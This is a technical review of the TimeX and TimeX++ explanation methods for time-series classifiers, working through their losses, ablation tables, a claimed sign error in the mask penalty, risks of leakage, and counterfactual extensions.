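The straight-through estimator gets around this by using different functions in the forward and backward passes. TimeX first adds random noise to the log-odds of p and converts the result to a soft value between 0 and 1, say 0.83. It rounds this to 1 and gives the surrogate the complete observation. When it computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and treats the mask as 0.83. The gradient is therefore approximate, and Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the technique has little theoretical justification, although it works in practice.

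The random draws rank the observations, which a binary mask can't do by itself. If the peak in the toy case has a 0.6 probability of being kept, the surrogate loses it in 40% of draws and often gets the label wrong, so training raises that probability. Keeping the unimportant observation doesn't help the surrogate get the label right, so training doesn't raise its probability in this way.

### Filling the gaps and copying the encoder

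TimeX has two ways to apply a mask. In a transformer, each time step collects information from the others through attention weights, and TimeX can set the weights for removed steps to zero. Where the architecture or the number of sensors rules this out, it replaces the values directly:

$$x^m = M\odot x+(1-M)\odot b$$

M is the binary mask, ⊙ is element-wise multiplication, and b is noise. TimeX draws each value of b from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of that sensor at that time step across the dataset. Because the draws are independent, jagged noise replaces the masked-out parts of a smooth heartbeat signal.

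A masked heartbeat is out-of-distribution for the explained model, so TimeX gives that model only complete heartbeats. It copies the encoder's weights into a second encoder, G<sup>E</sup>, and fine-tunes the copy on masked heartbeats. The two models must then agree as closely as possible, even though the copy receives only parts of each heartbeat.

### Matching similarities between samples

The most obvious way to make them agree is to require that each masked heartbeat have the same embedding as the complete one. Queen and colleagues consider this too strict, because it would stop the surrogate from representing features of the explanations that the original latent space lacks. Their alternative, model behaviour consistency, compares pairs of samples. If the explained model treats two heartbeats as similar, the surrogate should treat their masked versions as similar too:

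$$\mathcal{L}_{MBC}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(D_Z(z_i,z_j)-D_{Z^E}(z_i^E,z_j^E)\bigr)^2$$

N is the number of samples in a training batch, z is an embedding from the explained model, and z<sup>E</sup> is one from the surrogate. TimeX sets D to cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose two heartbeats have a similarity of 0.9 in the explained model and their masked versions have a similarity of 0.4 in the surrogate. The loss for this pair is (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25. Training can reduce this loss by changing the surrogate's weights or by changing the masks so that they keep whatever makes the two heartbeats alike. If the similarity in the surrogate rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.01. The ECG experiments use batches of 16, which contain 120 pairs.

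This loss does not fix the surrogate's embeddings, because rotating its whole latent space would change every embedding but none of the similarities, and the loss would stay the same. *Relational Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2019) used a similar idea to train small image networks to imitate a larger one, by having them reproduce the distances between images in the larger network's latent space.

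TimeX adds a label-consistency loss so that the predictions agree as well. The formula in the paper also compares pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LC}=\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(D_{JS}\bigl(F(z_i)\,\|\,F(z_j)\bigr)-D_{JS}\bigl(F^E(z_i^E)\,\|\,F^E(z_j^E)\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

D<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of class probabilities, and F<sup>E</sup> is the surrogate's predictor. Taken literally, this formula would give a loss of zero to a surrogate that always swapped "left bundle branch block" and "right bundle branch block", because swapping the labels leaves the divergence between any two predictions unchanged. But the paper's definition of consistency requires the two models' predictions to match for every sample. Liu and colleagues also describe the loss as a comparison between the two models' outputs for the same sample, so the pairwise form may be a notation error.

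The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{MBC}+\lambda_{LC}\mathcal{L}_{LC}+\lambda_E(\mathcal{L}_m+\lambda_{con}\mathcal{L}_{con})$$

In the experiments with ground-truth explanations, λ<sub>LC</sub> is 1 and the other two weights are 2. TimeX trains the generator, the copied encoder and the new predictor together.

### What the ablations show

Queen and colleagues tested versions of TimeX on the ECG data and two synthetic datasets. In FreqShapes, the direction and spacing of spikes determine the class. SeqComb-MV spreads the rising and falling stretches of SeqComb-UV over four sensors. The AUPRC values were as follows:

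| Version | ECG | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TimeX | 0.472 | 0.832 | 0.688 |
| Without the straight-through estimator | 0.401 | 0.670 | 0.569 |
| Direct alignment instead of behaviour consistency | 0.477 | 0.701 | 0.665 |
| Label consistency alone | 0.370 | 0.263 | 0.079 |
| Behaviour consistency alone | 0.162 | 0.232 | 0.076 |

The results support binary masks. Without the straight-through estimator, AUPRC is lower on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues found the same for TimeX++ on the ECG data, where AUPRC fell from 0.660 to 0.615. For TimeX on the ECG data, the largest drop is in recall, which falls from 0.446 to 0.156 when averaged over all cut-offs. The toy case suggests that recall falls because a continuous mask can preserve a pattern while giving it low values, so fewer of the right observations exceed a given cut-off. Precision is less affected, and on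 SeqComb-MV it is higher with continuous masks, at 0.872 against 0.833.

The results for behaviour consistency are more mixed. Alone, it does very badly on SeqComb-MV, with an AUPRC of 0.076. A random map would score about 0.025 to 0.05, since the signal covers 20 to 40 of 800 observations. Park and colleagues had warned that distance-based losses are inadequate alone where individual outputs matter, as they do in classification. Label consistency alone does nearly as badly on the synthetic data, but the two work well together. On the ECG data, label consistency alone achieves most of the final score, and behaviour consistency adds 0.102.

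This is good evidence for matching the latent space as well as the predictions. The evidence is weaker for matching similarities between pairs, which is the paper's more distinctive idea. The third row of the table replaces behaviour consistency with SimCLR, a contrastive loss that pulls each masked sample's embedding towards the original embedding of the same sample and away from those of other samples. Queen and colleagues argue against this kind of direct alignment, but it does about as well as behaviour consistency on the ECG data, only slightly worse on SeqComb-MV, and clearly worse on FreqShapes. It also has lower average precision on the ECG data (0.490 against 0.566) and takes more computation.

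All these scores measure recovery of the QRS complex or the planted signal, not faithfulness to the explained model.

### Landmarks

An attribution map for one heartbeat doesn't show whether the model treats other heartbeats the same way. TimeX addresses this with landmarks, which are points in the surrogate's latent space that each stand for a group of similar explanations. It starts with 50 landmarks, placed at the embeddings of randomly chosen training samples from every class.

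During training, TimeX replaces each explanation's embedding with a randomly chosen landmark, favouring those most similar to the embedding. It then computes the behaviour-consistency loss on the landmarks. If the explained model gives two heartbeats a similarity of 0.9, the landmarks that replace them should also have a similarity of about 0.9. This loss updates only the landmarks. TimeX blocks its gradient from reaching the generator and the surrogate, so training the landmarks can't make the maps worse.

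Some landmarks end up far from any sample, so after training, TimeX matches each training explanation to its nearest landmark and discards landmarks with too few matches. A landmark is only a list of numbers, so people have to look at the real samples around it to interpret it. For the ECG data, Queen and colleagues show the three nearest explanations for each of two landmarks. Within each group, the heartbeats have similar shapes and the masks highlight similar parts, while the two groups clearly differ. With such groups, a cardiologist could check a handful of typical patterns instead of thousands of separate maps.

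An appendix tests this on a larger scale. Queen and colleagues took the five nearest explanations to each of the ten best landmarks, kept the ten highest-scored time steps of each explanation, and compared their shapes using dynamic time warping, a distance measure that can stretch one series in time to fit another. The shapes were more alike than those in groups of five random explanations. But neighbours in a sensible latent space should resemble one another whether or not a landmark lies between them, so this result is stronger evidence for the quality of the space than for that of the landmarks.

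A second test compares the landmarks with k-means, a standard clustering method, and with randomly chosen centres, using 50 groups each time. The adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between the groups and the true classes, was 0.152 for landmarks, 0.025 for k-means and 0.027 for random centres. Normalized mutual information, another measure of agreement, was 0.191, 0.147 and 0.109 respectively. The landmarks do best on both, but the adjusted Rand index is hard to interpret with so many groups. With three equal classes, 50 equal groups would have an index of only about 0.08 even if each group contained a single class, so part of the landmarks' lead may come from having a few large groups.

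### Access, run time and other models

TimeX needs the explained model's weights to copy the encoder, and its embeddings to compute the behaviour-consistency loss. So it can't explain a model available only through an interface that returns predictions, which Liu and colleagues count as one of its main drawbacks. WinIT needs only predictions, while IG needs gradients. TimeX also requires a second encoder and a generator at least as large, which Queen and colleagues acknowledge may be a problem for big models.

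In return, explaining a new sample takes only one pass through the generator. The run times in seconds were as follows:

| Method | PAM: training | PAM: explaining 534 samples | Epilepsy: training | Epilepsy: explaining 2,300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX | 580 | 1.04 | 247 | 1.07 |
| WinIT | 1,810 | 5,730 | 93.3 | 84.7 |
| Dynamask | none | 102 | none | 358 |

PAM samples have 17 sensors and 600 time steps, and Epilepsy samples are single-channel brain recordings of 178 steps. Dynamask has no training stage but fits a new mask to every sample. At these speeds, TimeX takes less total time than Dynamask after about 3,100 samples on PAM and 1,600 on Epilepsy. TimeX is therefore better suited to explaining large numbers of samples, such as every heartbeat a hospital records, than the ten or so a researcher might examine.

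The main experiments use TimeX to explain transformers, but Queen and colleagues also tested it on a convolutional network and an LSTM, a recurrent network. On the ECG data, TimeX had an AUPRC of 0.784 with the convolutional network, against 0.495 for IG, and 0.606 with the LSTM, against 0.504 for IG. On SeqComb-MV, training failed to converge for the LSTM, and TimeX had an AUPRC of 0.130, against 0.352 for WinIT. On real data without a ground truth, a user would have to notice such a failure from the training losses, because the generator outputs a map whether or not training converges.

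TimeX also worked on irregularly sampled data. When Queen and colleagues dropped an average of 15% of the time steps from SeqComb-MV, TimeX had an AUPRC of 0.434, compared with 0.286 for integrated gradients (IG).

Forecasting has no classes, so Queen and colleagues replaced the label-consistency loss with the squared difference between forecasts. They tried this on ETTh1, a set of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, and show two examples. In both, the mask highlights the latest time steps. It also highlights an earlier rise in the example where the forecast rises, and an earlier spike in the one where the forecast begins with a sharp spike. They suggest that the model used the earlier rise as a reference, but a resemblance between the highlighted stretch and the forecast is weak evidence of that. They rightly call the experiment preliminary.

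### Does the map explain the model or its copy?

The main objection to TimeX is that its maps show which observations the surrogate needs, and the surrogate is a different model from the one being explained. Liu and colleagues argue that the two models' explanations may differ even when their behaviour is consistent. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) repeats this point. Liu and colleagues also argue that a retrained copy can learn to recognise a label signal hidden in the masked input.

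Suppose the explained model recognises bundle branch block from the T wave, while the generator keeps only the QRS complex. Fine-tuning can train the copy to classify from the QRS complex, because it carries the same diagnosis. The two models would agree on nearly every label. They could also agree on which heartbeats are similar, since patients with the same condition have similar QRS complexes and similar T waves. All the losses would be low and the map would match the cardiologists' ground truth, but it would mark the wrong part of the heartbeat as the one the explained model uses.

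Work on related methods shows that such copies can differ from their originals. Park and colleagues trained a small network purely to reproduce the distances in a larger one. When each network searched for pictures of the same type of car, the small network's closest match was correct 81.7% of the time, against 77.2% for the larger one. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned trained graph networks on masked inputs, and average accuracy on one dataset of handwritten digits rose from 87.2% to 92.4%, so many individual predictions must have changed. These comparisons are imperfect because Park and colleagues used a smaller network with a different architecture, and Miao and colleagues trained towards the true labels, not the original network's outputs.

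The difference in purpose matters too. Miao and colleagues wanted a model that predicts well and shows which parts of the graph it uses. Their fine-tuned network makes the predictions, so a user needs a map that is faithful to that network. In TimeX, the original model still makes the predictions, and the map comes from a separate network used only to produce it.

Queen and colleagues see this separation as an advantage. Models built to be interpretable often predict less accurately, and TimeX avoids this loss of accuracy because it leaves the original model unchanged. They also argue that masking the original's inputs directly would produce out-of-distribution inputs, and that matching both the latent space and the predictions captures more of a model's behaviour than matching labels alone. The last argument is partly convincing, because each extra requirement rules out some surrogates that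 work differently from the original. But these requirements don't rule out the T-wave case, in which two parts of the input carry the same information.

Oublal and colleagues' definition of faithfulness has the same gap. It requires the explained model's output to be predictable from the explanation, and a surrogate that always agreed with the model would meet that requirement whichever wave it used. They therefore add the causal requirement that explanations reflect how changes to the input alter the model's output. Checking this for TimeX means changing the highlighted observations and running the explained model on the result, which brings back the out-of-distribution inputs that the surrogate was meant to avoid.

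## What does TimeX++ change by using the information bottleneck?

TimeX's maps may explain the copy instead of the original, because the original never processes a masked series. TimeX++ uses the original model instead of a copy. It trains a small network to turn each masked series into a complete one that resembles the real data, and runs the original on the result. It also drops TimeX's landmarks. Liu and colleagues base the design on the information bottleneck, the principle that an explanation should carry as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the input. They modify this principle twice before using it, and the second modification contains an error.

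### Measuring an explanation in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If "left bundle branch block" and "right bundle branch block" are equally likely, the label Y has an entropy H(Y) of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which an explanation X′ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(X';Y)=\sum_{x',y}p(x',y)\log\frac{p(x',y)}{p(x')\,p(y)}=H(Y)-H(Y|X')$$

H(Y|X′) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the explanation X′ is known. If the two labels are equally likely beforehand, an explanation that determines the label leaves no uncertainty, so it gives 1 bit of information. One that always makes one of the labels 90% likely leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it gives 0.53 bits. *MixupExplainer* (2023) points out for graphs that H(Y) doesn't depend on the explanation, so maximising the information about the label means minimising H(Y|X′).

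The bottleneck objective subtracts the information that the explanation carries about the whole input X:

$$\max_{X'}\; I(Y;X')-\alpha\, I(X;X')$$

The number α sets the penalty for each unit of information that an explanation keeps about the input. If both the complete heartbeat and the QRS complex are enough to determine the label, the QRS complex scores higher, because the complete heartbeat also contains information about the patient's heart rate, the shape of the T wave and the noise of the electrodes.

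### Explanations that only signal the label

Mutual information does not depend on how the explanation conveys the label, which leads to the signalling problem. Suppose an explainer keeps the first value of the trace whenever the label is "left" and the last value whenever it is "right". Anyone who knows this code can read off the label, although neither value has anything to do with the diagnosis. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), by Huang, Shirani and Luo, shows that for some graph tasks such an explanation can be optimal under the bottleneck even though it adds nothing to the predicted label.

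In Liu and colleagues' time-series example, every value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 if the value at position n is positive and 0 otherwise. A good explanation keeps the value at position n. Their signalling explainer instead keeps the largest value in the series when the label is 0 and the smallest when it is 1, so in a long series it shows +1 for label 0 and −1 for label 1. This explanation carries 1 bit about the label and, by their calculation, 1 bit about the input, so it is optimal.

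The good explanation also carries 1 bit about each, so the two tie at 1 − α. They tie only if the position of the kept value is hidden. A masked series shows that position, so someone who knows the code learns both the value shown and the opposite value at position n. That is at least 2 bits about the input, so the signalling explainer scores at most 1 − 2α, which is lower than the good explanation's score. The example is therefore weaker than it looks, but the graph result stands, and the objective still does not require an explanation to make sense to the model.

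TimeX++ replaces I(Y;X′) with label consistency, which compares the explained model's prediction on the original input with its prediction on the explanation. A heartbeat classifier wasn't trained to treat keeping the first value as a code for "left", so an arbitrary code like this shouldn't lead it to the right label. This works as long as there is no other trained network between the mask and the classifier that could translate the code, but TimeX++ has one.

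### Fewer bits or fewer observations

The other half of the objective is meant to keep explanations small, but it measures size in bits rather than in observations. In a second example from Liu and colleagues, the early values of a series are coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. The value at position n is the sum of n coin flips plus Gaussian noise, and the label depends only on whether that value exceeds n/2. That one value is a complete explanation, but it is a real number, which carries infinitely many bits when known exactly. The objective therefore favours all the earlier coin flips, although there are more of them and they don't fully determine the label.

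Recorded data have finite precision, so the infinity never arises in practice. With n = 10, the decisive value carries about 6 bits if the sensor records one decimal place and nearly 10 if it records two, while the nine earlier coin flips carry 9 bits. Which explanation carries fewer bits would therefore depend on rounding. This supports the conclusion that mutual information is a poor measure of an explanation's size. It is also hard to estimate for long series without a lot of data.

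Liu and colleagues therefore replace it with two quantities that depend only on the mask:

$$\min\; -\mathrm{LC}(Y;Y')+\mathbb{E}_X\Bigl[\alpha\sum_{t,d}H(M_{t,d})+\gamma|M|\Bigr]$$

LC is label consistency, Y′ is the model's label for the explanation, and |M| is the number of observations that the mask M keeps. H(M) is the entropy of the decision to keep an observation. It is highest when the keep probability p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Minimising this objective would produce a mask that keeps few observations and has keep probabilities near 0 or 1, as claimed in the paper.

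### The mask penalty has the wrong sign

TimeX++ doesn't train on that objective. An appendix to the paper converts the two mask terms into the KL divergence between the keep probability p and a fixed probability r, which is the penalty that TimeX already used. The conversion fails. Written out, the KL divergence for one observation is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(p)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(r)\bigr)=-H(p)+p\,\ln\frac{1-r}{r}-\ln(1-r)$$

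The entropy has a minus sign here and a plus sign in the objective above, so minimising the KL divergence rewards uncertainty about which observations to keep. The middle term penalises keeping observations only when r is below 0.5. At r = 0.5, the value that TimeX++ uses almost everywhere, that term is zero and the divergence is ln 2 − H(p), which is lowest at p = 0.5.

The appendix goes wrong in two steps. It fixes the average share of kept observations in advance, which turns the size term into a constant that can no longer make masks smaller. It then equates the entropy plus this constant with the KL divergence, which reverses the sign of the entropy. For r = 0.5, the two sides of that supposed equation have these values per observation, in units of α and with natural logarithms:

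| Keep probability p | Entropy plus constant | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 2.08, so whatever lowers one side raises the other by the same amount.

The penalty comes from Miao and colleagues, who derived it differently and described its effect correctly. In their method, the penalty makes the choice of every part of a graph as random as possible, and the prediction loss then removes the randomness from the parts that matter. They state that they use no sparsity constraint, and found that keeping r away from zero often made explanations more robust. Performance fell more when they turned off the random sampling than when they removed the penalty. When the formula is applied to a time series, it limits how much the mask itself can reveal about the input, because the formula doesn't include the values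 of the observations. This limit is close to the ordinary bottleneck, which the modified objective was supposed to replace.

The tests of r also fit this account. Liu and colleagues describe r as governing sparsity and varied it on the ECG data, FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV. Low values did worse, mainly because recall fell, and results were stable between 0.4 and 0.7. At r = 0.7 the middle term is negative, so the penalty rewards keeping observations. The maps were still about as good, so sparsity can't be what makes the penalty work. The follow-up by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, still calls the version with r = 0.5 a sparse prior.

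The error does little harm when people use the map only to rank observations, because the important ones can still score higher than the rest. It matters when people take the scores literally. The penalty pulls an irrelevant observation towards 0.5, not 0, so a score of 0.5 may mean "no evidence" instead of "half as important". The published algorithm also ends by sampling a binary mask from the probabilities. If the 45 observations of a QRS complex had probabilities near 1 and the other 315 stayed near 0.5, that mask would keep about 200 of the 360 observations.

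### From the mask to the explained model

The mask side of TimeX++ is therefore much the same as in TimeX, including the transformer that produces the probabilities, the straight-through estimator and the penalty on jumps. The real change is in how TimeX++ tests a mask. Each training step involves four components:

| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The complete series X | Keep probabilities and a binary mask M |
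| Padding | X, M and random noise | Reference series |
| Conditioner | The complete series X and M | Generated series |
| Explained model | X and, separately, the generated series | Two sets of class probabilities |

TimeX++ pads the series the same way TimeX does, filling the gaps with noise that matches each sensor's mean and variance at that time step. It uses the padded series only as a target for the conditioner and never passes it to a classifier.

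The conditioner is a small feed-forward network whose output has the same shape as the input. For a heartbeat, it takes the 360 values and the mask's 360 zeros and ones, and produces 360 new values. Three losses constrain this generated series, X̃.

Label consistency requires the explained model, f, to respond to X̃ as it does to X:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LC}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{JS}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\bigr)\bigr]$$

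If the model gives "left bundle branch block" a probability of 0.95 on the original heartbeat and 0.80 on the generated one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.03. If the second probability is 0.40, the divergence is 0.19. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The distribution loss, L<sub>KL</sub>, is the KL divergence between the distributions of the real and generated series. It is meant to prevent out-of-distribution inputs. Because it compares whole distributions, it doesn't require a generated heartbeat to resemble the heartbeat it came from. The formula also doesn't specify how to estimate the two distributions.

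The reference-distance loss keeps the generated series close to the padded reference X̃<sup>r</sup>:

$$\mathcal{L}_{dr}=\frac{1}{T\times D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\tilde X_{t,d}-\tilde X^{r}_{t,d}\bigr)^2$$

T is the number of time steps and D the number of sensors. With the mask penalties collected in L<sub>M</sub>, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_M+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{dr}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}+\mathcal{L}_{LC}$$

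Liu and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 1 on every dataset. They train the extractor and the conditioner together and leave the explained model unchanged. After training, the extractor alone can produce new maps.

### What the conditioner can leak

The conditioner receives the complete series, including the observations that the mask removes, and nothing in its architecture stops it from copying them into the generated series. If it did, the model would return the right label whatever the mask kept, and label consistency would no longer test the mask.

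Only the reference-distance loss stands in the way. The conditioner can't predict the random noise in the reference, so the best it can do for a removed observation is to output the average. For a sensor with mean μ and variance σ² at that time step, the expected loss for a removed observation is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde x-\tilde x^{r})^2\bigr]=(\tilde x-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

The conditioner can't remove the σ² term, but it can reduce the other term to zero by setting x̃ to μ. The loss therefore moves TimeX++ towards the old technique of replacing removed values with averages, while the distribution loss favours a more realistic x̃.

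This penalizes leaking but doesn't prevent it. In data scaled to unit variance, moving ten of a heartbeat's 360 observations one standard deviation away from their averages adds 10/360, or about 0.03, to the loss. A wrong prediction can add up to 0.69, so a few well-placed changes could reduce the total loss by preventing one. Zheng and colleagues worry about a similar weakness in their extension to counterfactuals, where a generator can change a prediction by adding meaningless noise. Such noise could also preserve a prediction that the kept observations don't support.

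In the earlier T-wave case, the mask keeps only the QRS complex although the explained model relies on the T wave. This case shows how far TimeX++ improves on TimeX. TimeX++ can't retrain the model to use the QRS complex, so if the generated heartbeat has an average T wave, the predicted probability should fall and push the mask to include the T wave. But the conditioner could also reproduce the patient's T wave, either by copying it or by inferring it from the QRS complex. A direct check would be to hold the mask fixed, replace the removed part of the conditioner's input with the same part of another heartbeat, and see whether the model's output on the generated series changes.

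Optimising an extractor against a fixed model can also make its explanations worse even as the training loss falls. Miao and colleagues tested earlier methods of this kind on a dataset of molecules. Two of the methods found good explanations within the first five to ten passes through the training data, but the explanations became much worse with further training, even though the loss kept falling. Without ground-truth explanations, users can't tell when to stop training. TimeX++ has more safeguards than those methods, but a low training loss still doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

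### How much access TimeX++ needs

Liu and colleagues present TimeX++ as a method for black-box models, in contrast to TimeX. TimeX++ doesn't copy the explained model's weights, read its embeddings or depend on its architecture. However, label consistency is a function of f(X̃), and the algorithm trains the extractor and the conditioner by gradient descent on the total loss, so the gradient has to pass backwards through the explained model to reach them.

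TimeX++ needs a differentiable model and access to its gradients with respect to the input, as Integrated Gradients does. A hospital whose rented classifier returns only class probabilities could use WinIT but not TimeX++ as published, and TimeX++ can't explain a model built from decision trees. Estimating the gradients by changing one observation at a time would take 360 extra model runs per heartbeat at every training step. In the instructions published with their code, Liu and colleagues tell the user to supply the path to the saved predictor, so the code is written for users who have the model itself.

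The method also has to be trained again for each model it explains, which took 3 to 15 minutes per data split on one high-end graphics processor. After training, it produces maps about as quickly as TimeX, for example in 0.16 seconds for the PAM test data.

### What each loss contributes

Liu and colleagues removed the losses one at a time on three datasets. The AUPRC values were as follows:

| Version | ECG | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV |
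|---|---|---|---|
| Full TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.891 | 0.759 |
| Without the distribution loss | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.748 |
| Without label consistency | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.095 |
| Without the reference distance | 0.152 | 0.194 | 0.069 |

The reference distance matters most. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of a reference from which to generate an explanation. The equations suggest a more specific reason. Without this loss, the conditioner can copy the input, which makes the generated series equal to the original and the label consistency and distribution losses zero. If the map also gives every observation a probability of 0.5, the mask penalties are zero too. The total loss is then at its minimum, even though the map contains no information. The result on SeqComb-MV fits this explanation, because 0.069 is little better than the 0.025 to 0.05 of a random map.

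The distribution loss, the paper's main way of dealing with out-of-distribution inputs, contributes least. Removing it lowers the score by 0.018 on the ECG data, 0.061 on FreqShapes and 0.011 on SeqComb-MV. Either the generated series are realistic enough without it, or recovering the signal doesn't depend much on realism.

In the published equations, label consistency is the only loss that involves the explained model, so training without it never uses that model. Yet on the ECG data, TimeX++ trained without label consistency recovers the QRS complex with an AUPRC of 0.621, compared with 0.472 for the full TimeX. Liu and colleagues explain that TimeX++ generates series that stay within the data distribution and don't leak the label, but this doesn't account for how a map could reflect a model that wasn't used to produce it.

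The reference-distance loss is a possible explanation. Each removed observation adds at least its variance, σ², to this loss, so the penalty for removal is largest at the time steps where heartbeats differ most. If those steps coincide with the tall QRS spike, the map will highlight the spike for any classifier, including one that relies on the T wave. Whatever the cause, a high score on the ECG data is weak evidence that TimeX++ is faithful to the explained model. The synthetic datasets provide better evidence of faithfulness, since scores on them fall sharply without label consistency.

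### Are the generated series realistic?

Liu and colleagues compared the generated series with real ones on four synthetic datasets, using three measures. Kernel density estimation (KDE) centers a small probability distribution on each real series and combines them into one density. The logarithm of this density is high for a generated series that lies near many real ones. The KL divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compare two collections of series, and lower values mean greater similarity. MMD converts each series into a set of features and measures the distance between the two collections' average features.

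The alternatives were masked series with the gaps filled by zeros, averages or Gaussian noise. The table leaves out the zero-filled series, which did worse than TimeX++ throughout. LowVar is a two-sensor dataset in which an unusually quiet stretch determines the class.

| Dataset | KDE: averages | KDE: noise | KDE: TimeX++ | MMD: averages | MMD: noise | MMD: TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
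| FreqShapes | −36.5 | −53.9 | −28.8 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV | −83.0 | −100.0 | −57.9 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| SeqComb-MV | −230.3 | −260.2 | −191.3 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| LowVar | −429.3 | −474.5 | −426.4 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.073 |

TimeX++ also has the lowest KL divergence on all four datasets, so it comes first in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception is MMD on SeqComb-UV, where Gaussian noise scores about a ninth of TimeX++'s value. Zheng and colleagues reprint these results and state that TimeX++ has significantly lower MMD than conventional masking, without mentioning the exception. On LowVar, TimeX++ leads averages in KDE by only about one standard deviation.

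On SeqComb-UV, noise is the best filling by MMD and the worst by KDE. This is probably because the noise has the correct mean and variance at every time step, so the collection looks right, but each series is jagged, unlike real series. KDE is the more relevant measure here because the explained model processes one series at a time. However, KDE is unreliable for series with hundreds of values, and it can give bland series near the middle of the data higher scores than real ones. The comparison also lacks a KDE score for held-out real series, which would show what a normal score is.

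The tests can show that the explained model receives plausible inputs, but not that those inputs depend on what the mask kept. A conditioner that copied the original series would produce perfectly realistic inputs and make the mask irrelevant, so even perfect scores would be weak evidence that the explanations are good.

### The Florida flood data

Liu and colleagues also applied TimeX++ to hourly records from the lower Miami River for 2010 to 2020, divided into 573 one-week windows. The 13 inputs are water levels at five stations, gate and pump settings, and rainfall. A transformer classified each window as flood or no flood for one station, S1. The TimeX++ maps highlighted high water levels, wide gate openings and rain, while the TimeX maps were more erratic and sometimes missed important moments. Liu and colleagues take the TimeX++ maps as a sign that the transformer captures how open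 gates and rainfall raise flood risk.

The labels make this interpretation doubtful. A window counts as a flood if the water level at S1 exceeds its 95th percentile at any time during that same week, and this water level is one of the 13 inputs. The task is therefore to detect high water already in the data, not to predict it. The S1 readings alone determine the label, so the gate and rain data add no information about it.

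The transformer might still use the other sensors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.91. Comparing the level at S1 with the threshold would score 1, so the transformer hasn't fully learned that rule. The map could highlight the gates because the transformer relies on them, or the highlighting could be an error that happens to match what hydrologists expect.

The paper also reports that the transformer classifies the series generated by TimeX++ more accurately than the masked series from TimeX. This is expected because TimeX++ trains its conditioner to preserve the transformer's predictions, while TimeX prepares only its own copy of the transformer for masked inputs. A more informative test would be to replace the gate records of a flood week with those from a dry week and see whether the predicted probability falls.

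## How have later methods extended the information-bottleneck approach?

A counterfactual test changes part of the input to see whether the prediction changes. A simple example is replacing a flood week's gate records with a dry week's. Two papers from the summer of 2026 build such changes into the training of an explainer. Zheng and colleagues, in their unified version of TimeX++, use a mask to determine which observations a counterfactual may change. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, use counterfactuals to find what is necessary for a prediction. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, instead put the bottleneck inside a forecasting model, so that the mask controls which inputs the model receives.

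### Counterfactuals inside a mask

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that leads the model to a different, chosen label. For a heartbeat labelled "left bundle branch block", it shows what the trace would have to look like for the network to call it normal. The difficulty is that neural networks often switch labels after small changes scattered over the whole input, which look like noise and tell a cardiologist nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore allow changes only where the mask is 1:

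$$\tilde X = X + M\odot E$$

X is the original series, M is a binary mask and E contains the changes that a trained generator proposes. If the mask covers 30 of a heartbeat's 360 values, the other 330 stay the same. The label-consistency loss now compares the model's output with the target label instead of with the original prediction.

During training the formula has an extra term, ε, which another network computes from a randomly chosen real series of the target class. Since ε could alter any observation, the training loss penalises changes outside the mask:

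$$\mathcal{L}_{bound}=\frac{1}{TD}\sum_{t,d}\bigl[(1-M_{t,d})(\tilde X_{t,d}-X_{t,d})\bigr]^2$$

M⊙E is zero wherever the mask is zero, so this penalty constrains only ε, which the method drops after training. As written, the penalty doesn't limit how far values inside the mask can move.

The mask penalty also pulls the keep probabilities towards a target r, which is still 0.5 by default for attribution but 0.1 for counterfactuals. On its own, the lower target would leave about 36 of the 360 values open to change instead of 180. In tests, counterfactuals succeeded more often with a higher r but altered more of the series.

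Zheng and colleagues say that attributions and counterfactuals share a mask, and conclude that the counterfactuals verify the attributions causally. But their algorithm trains the mask network in one mode at a time, with a different r in each, so the two masks can highlight different observations. A fairer check would freeze the attribution mask and train only the generator that changes the observations inside it. Even if those changes flipped the prediction, that would be weak evidence for the attributions, because a large enough change almost anywhere in the series can flip it. For example, adding a second spike to a flat part of the series might change the label even if the original prediction didn't rely on that part.

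### Fewer changes, but larger ones

The main test asks each method to move a sample to a given target label. Validity is the share of attempts in which the prediction switches to the target, and confidence is the average probability that the model then gives the target. The last two columns measure the distance from the original series, and L2 gives more weight to large changes. The results on the ECG data were as follows:

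| Method | Validity | Confidence | Share of observations changed | Mean absolute change | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.084 | 0.251 | 0.767 |
| CoMTE | 1.000 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
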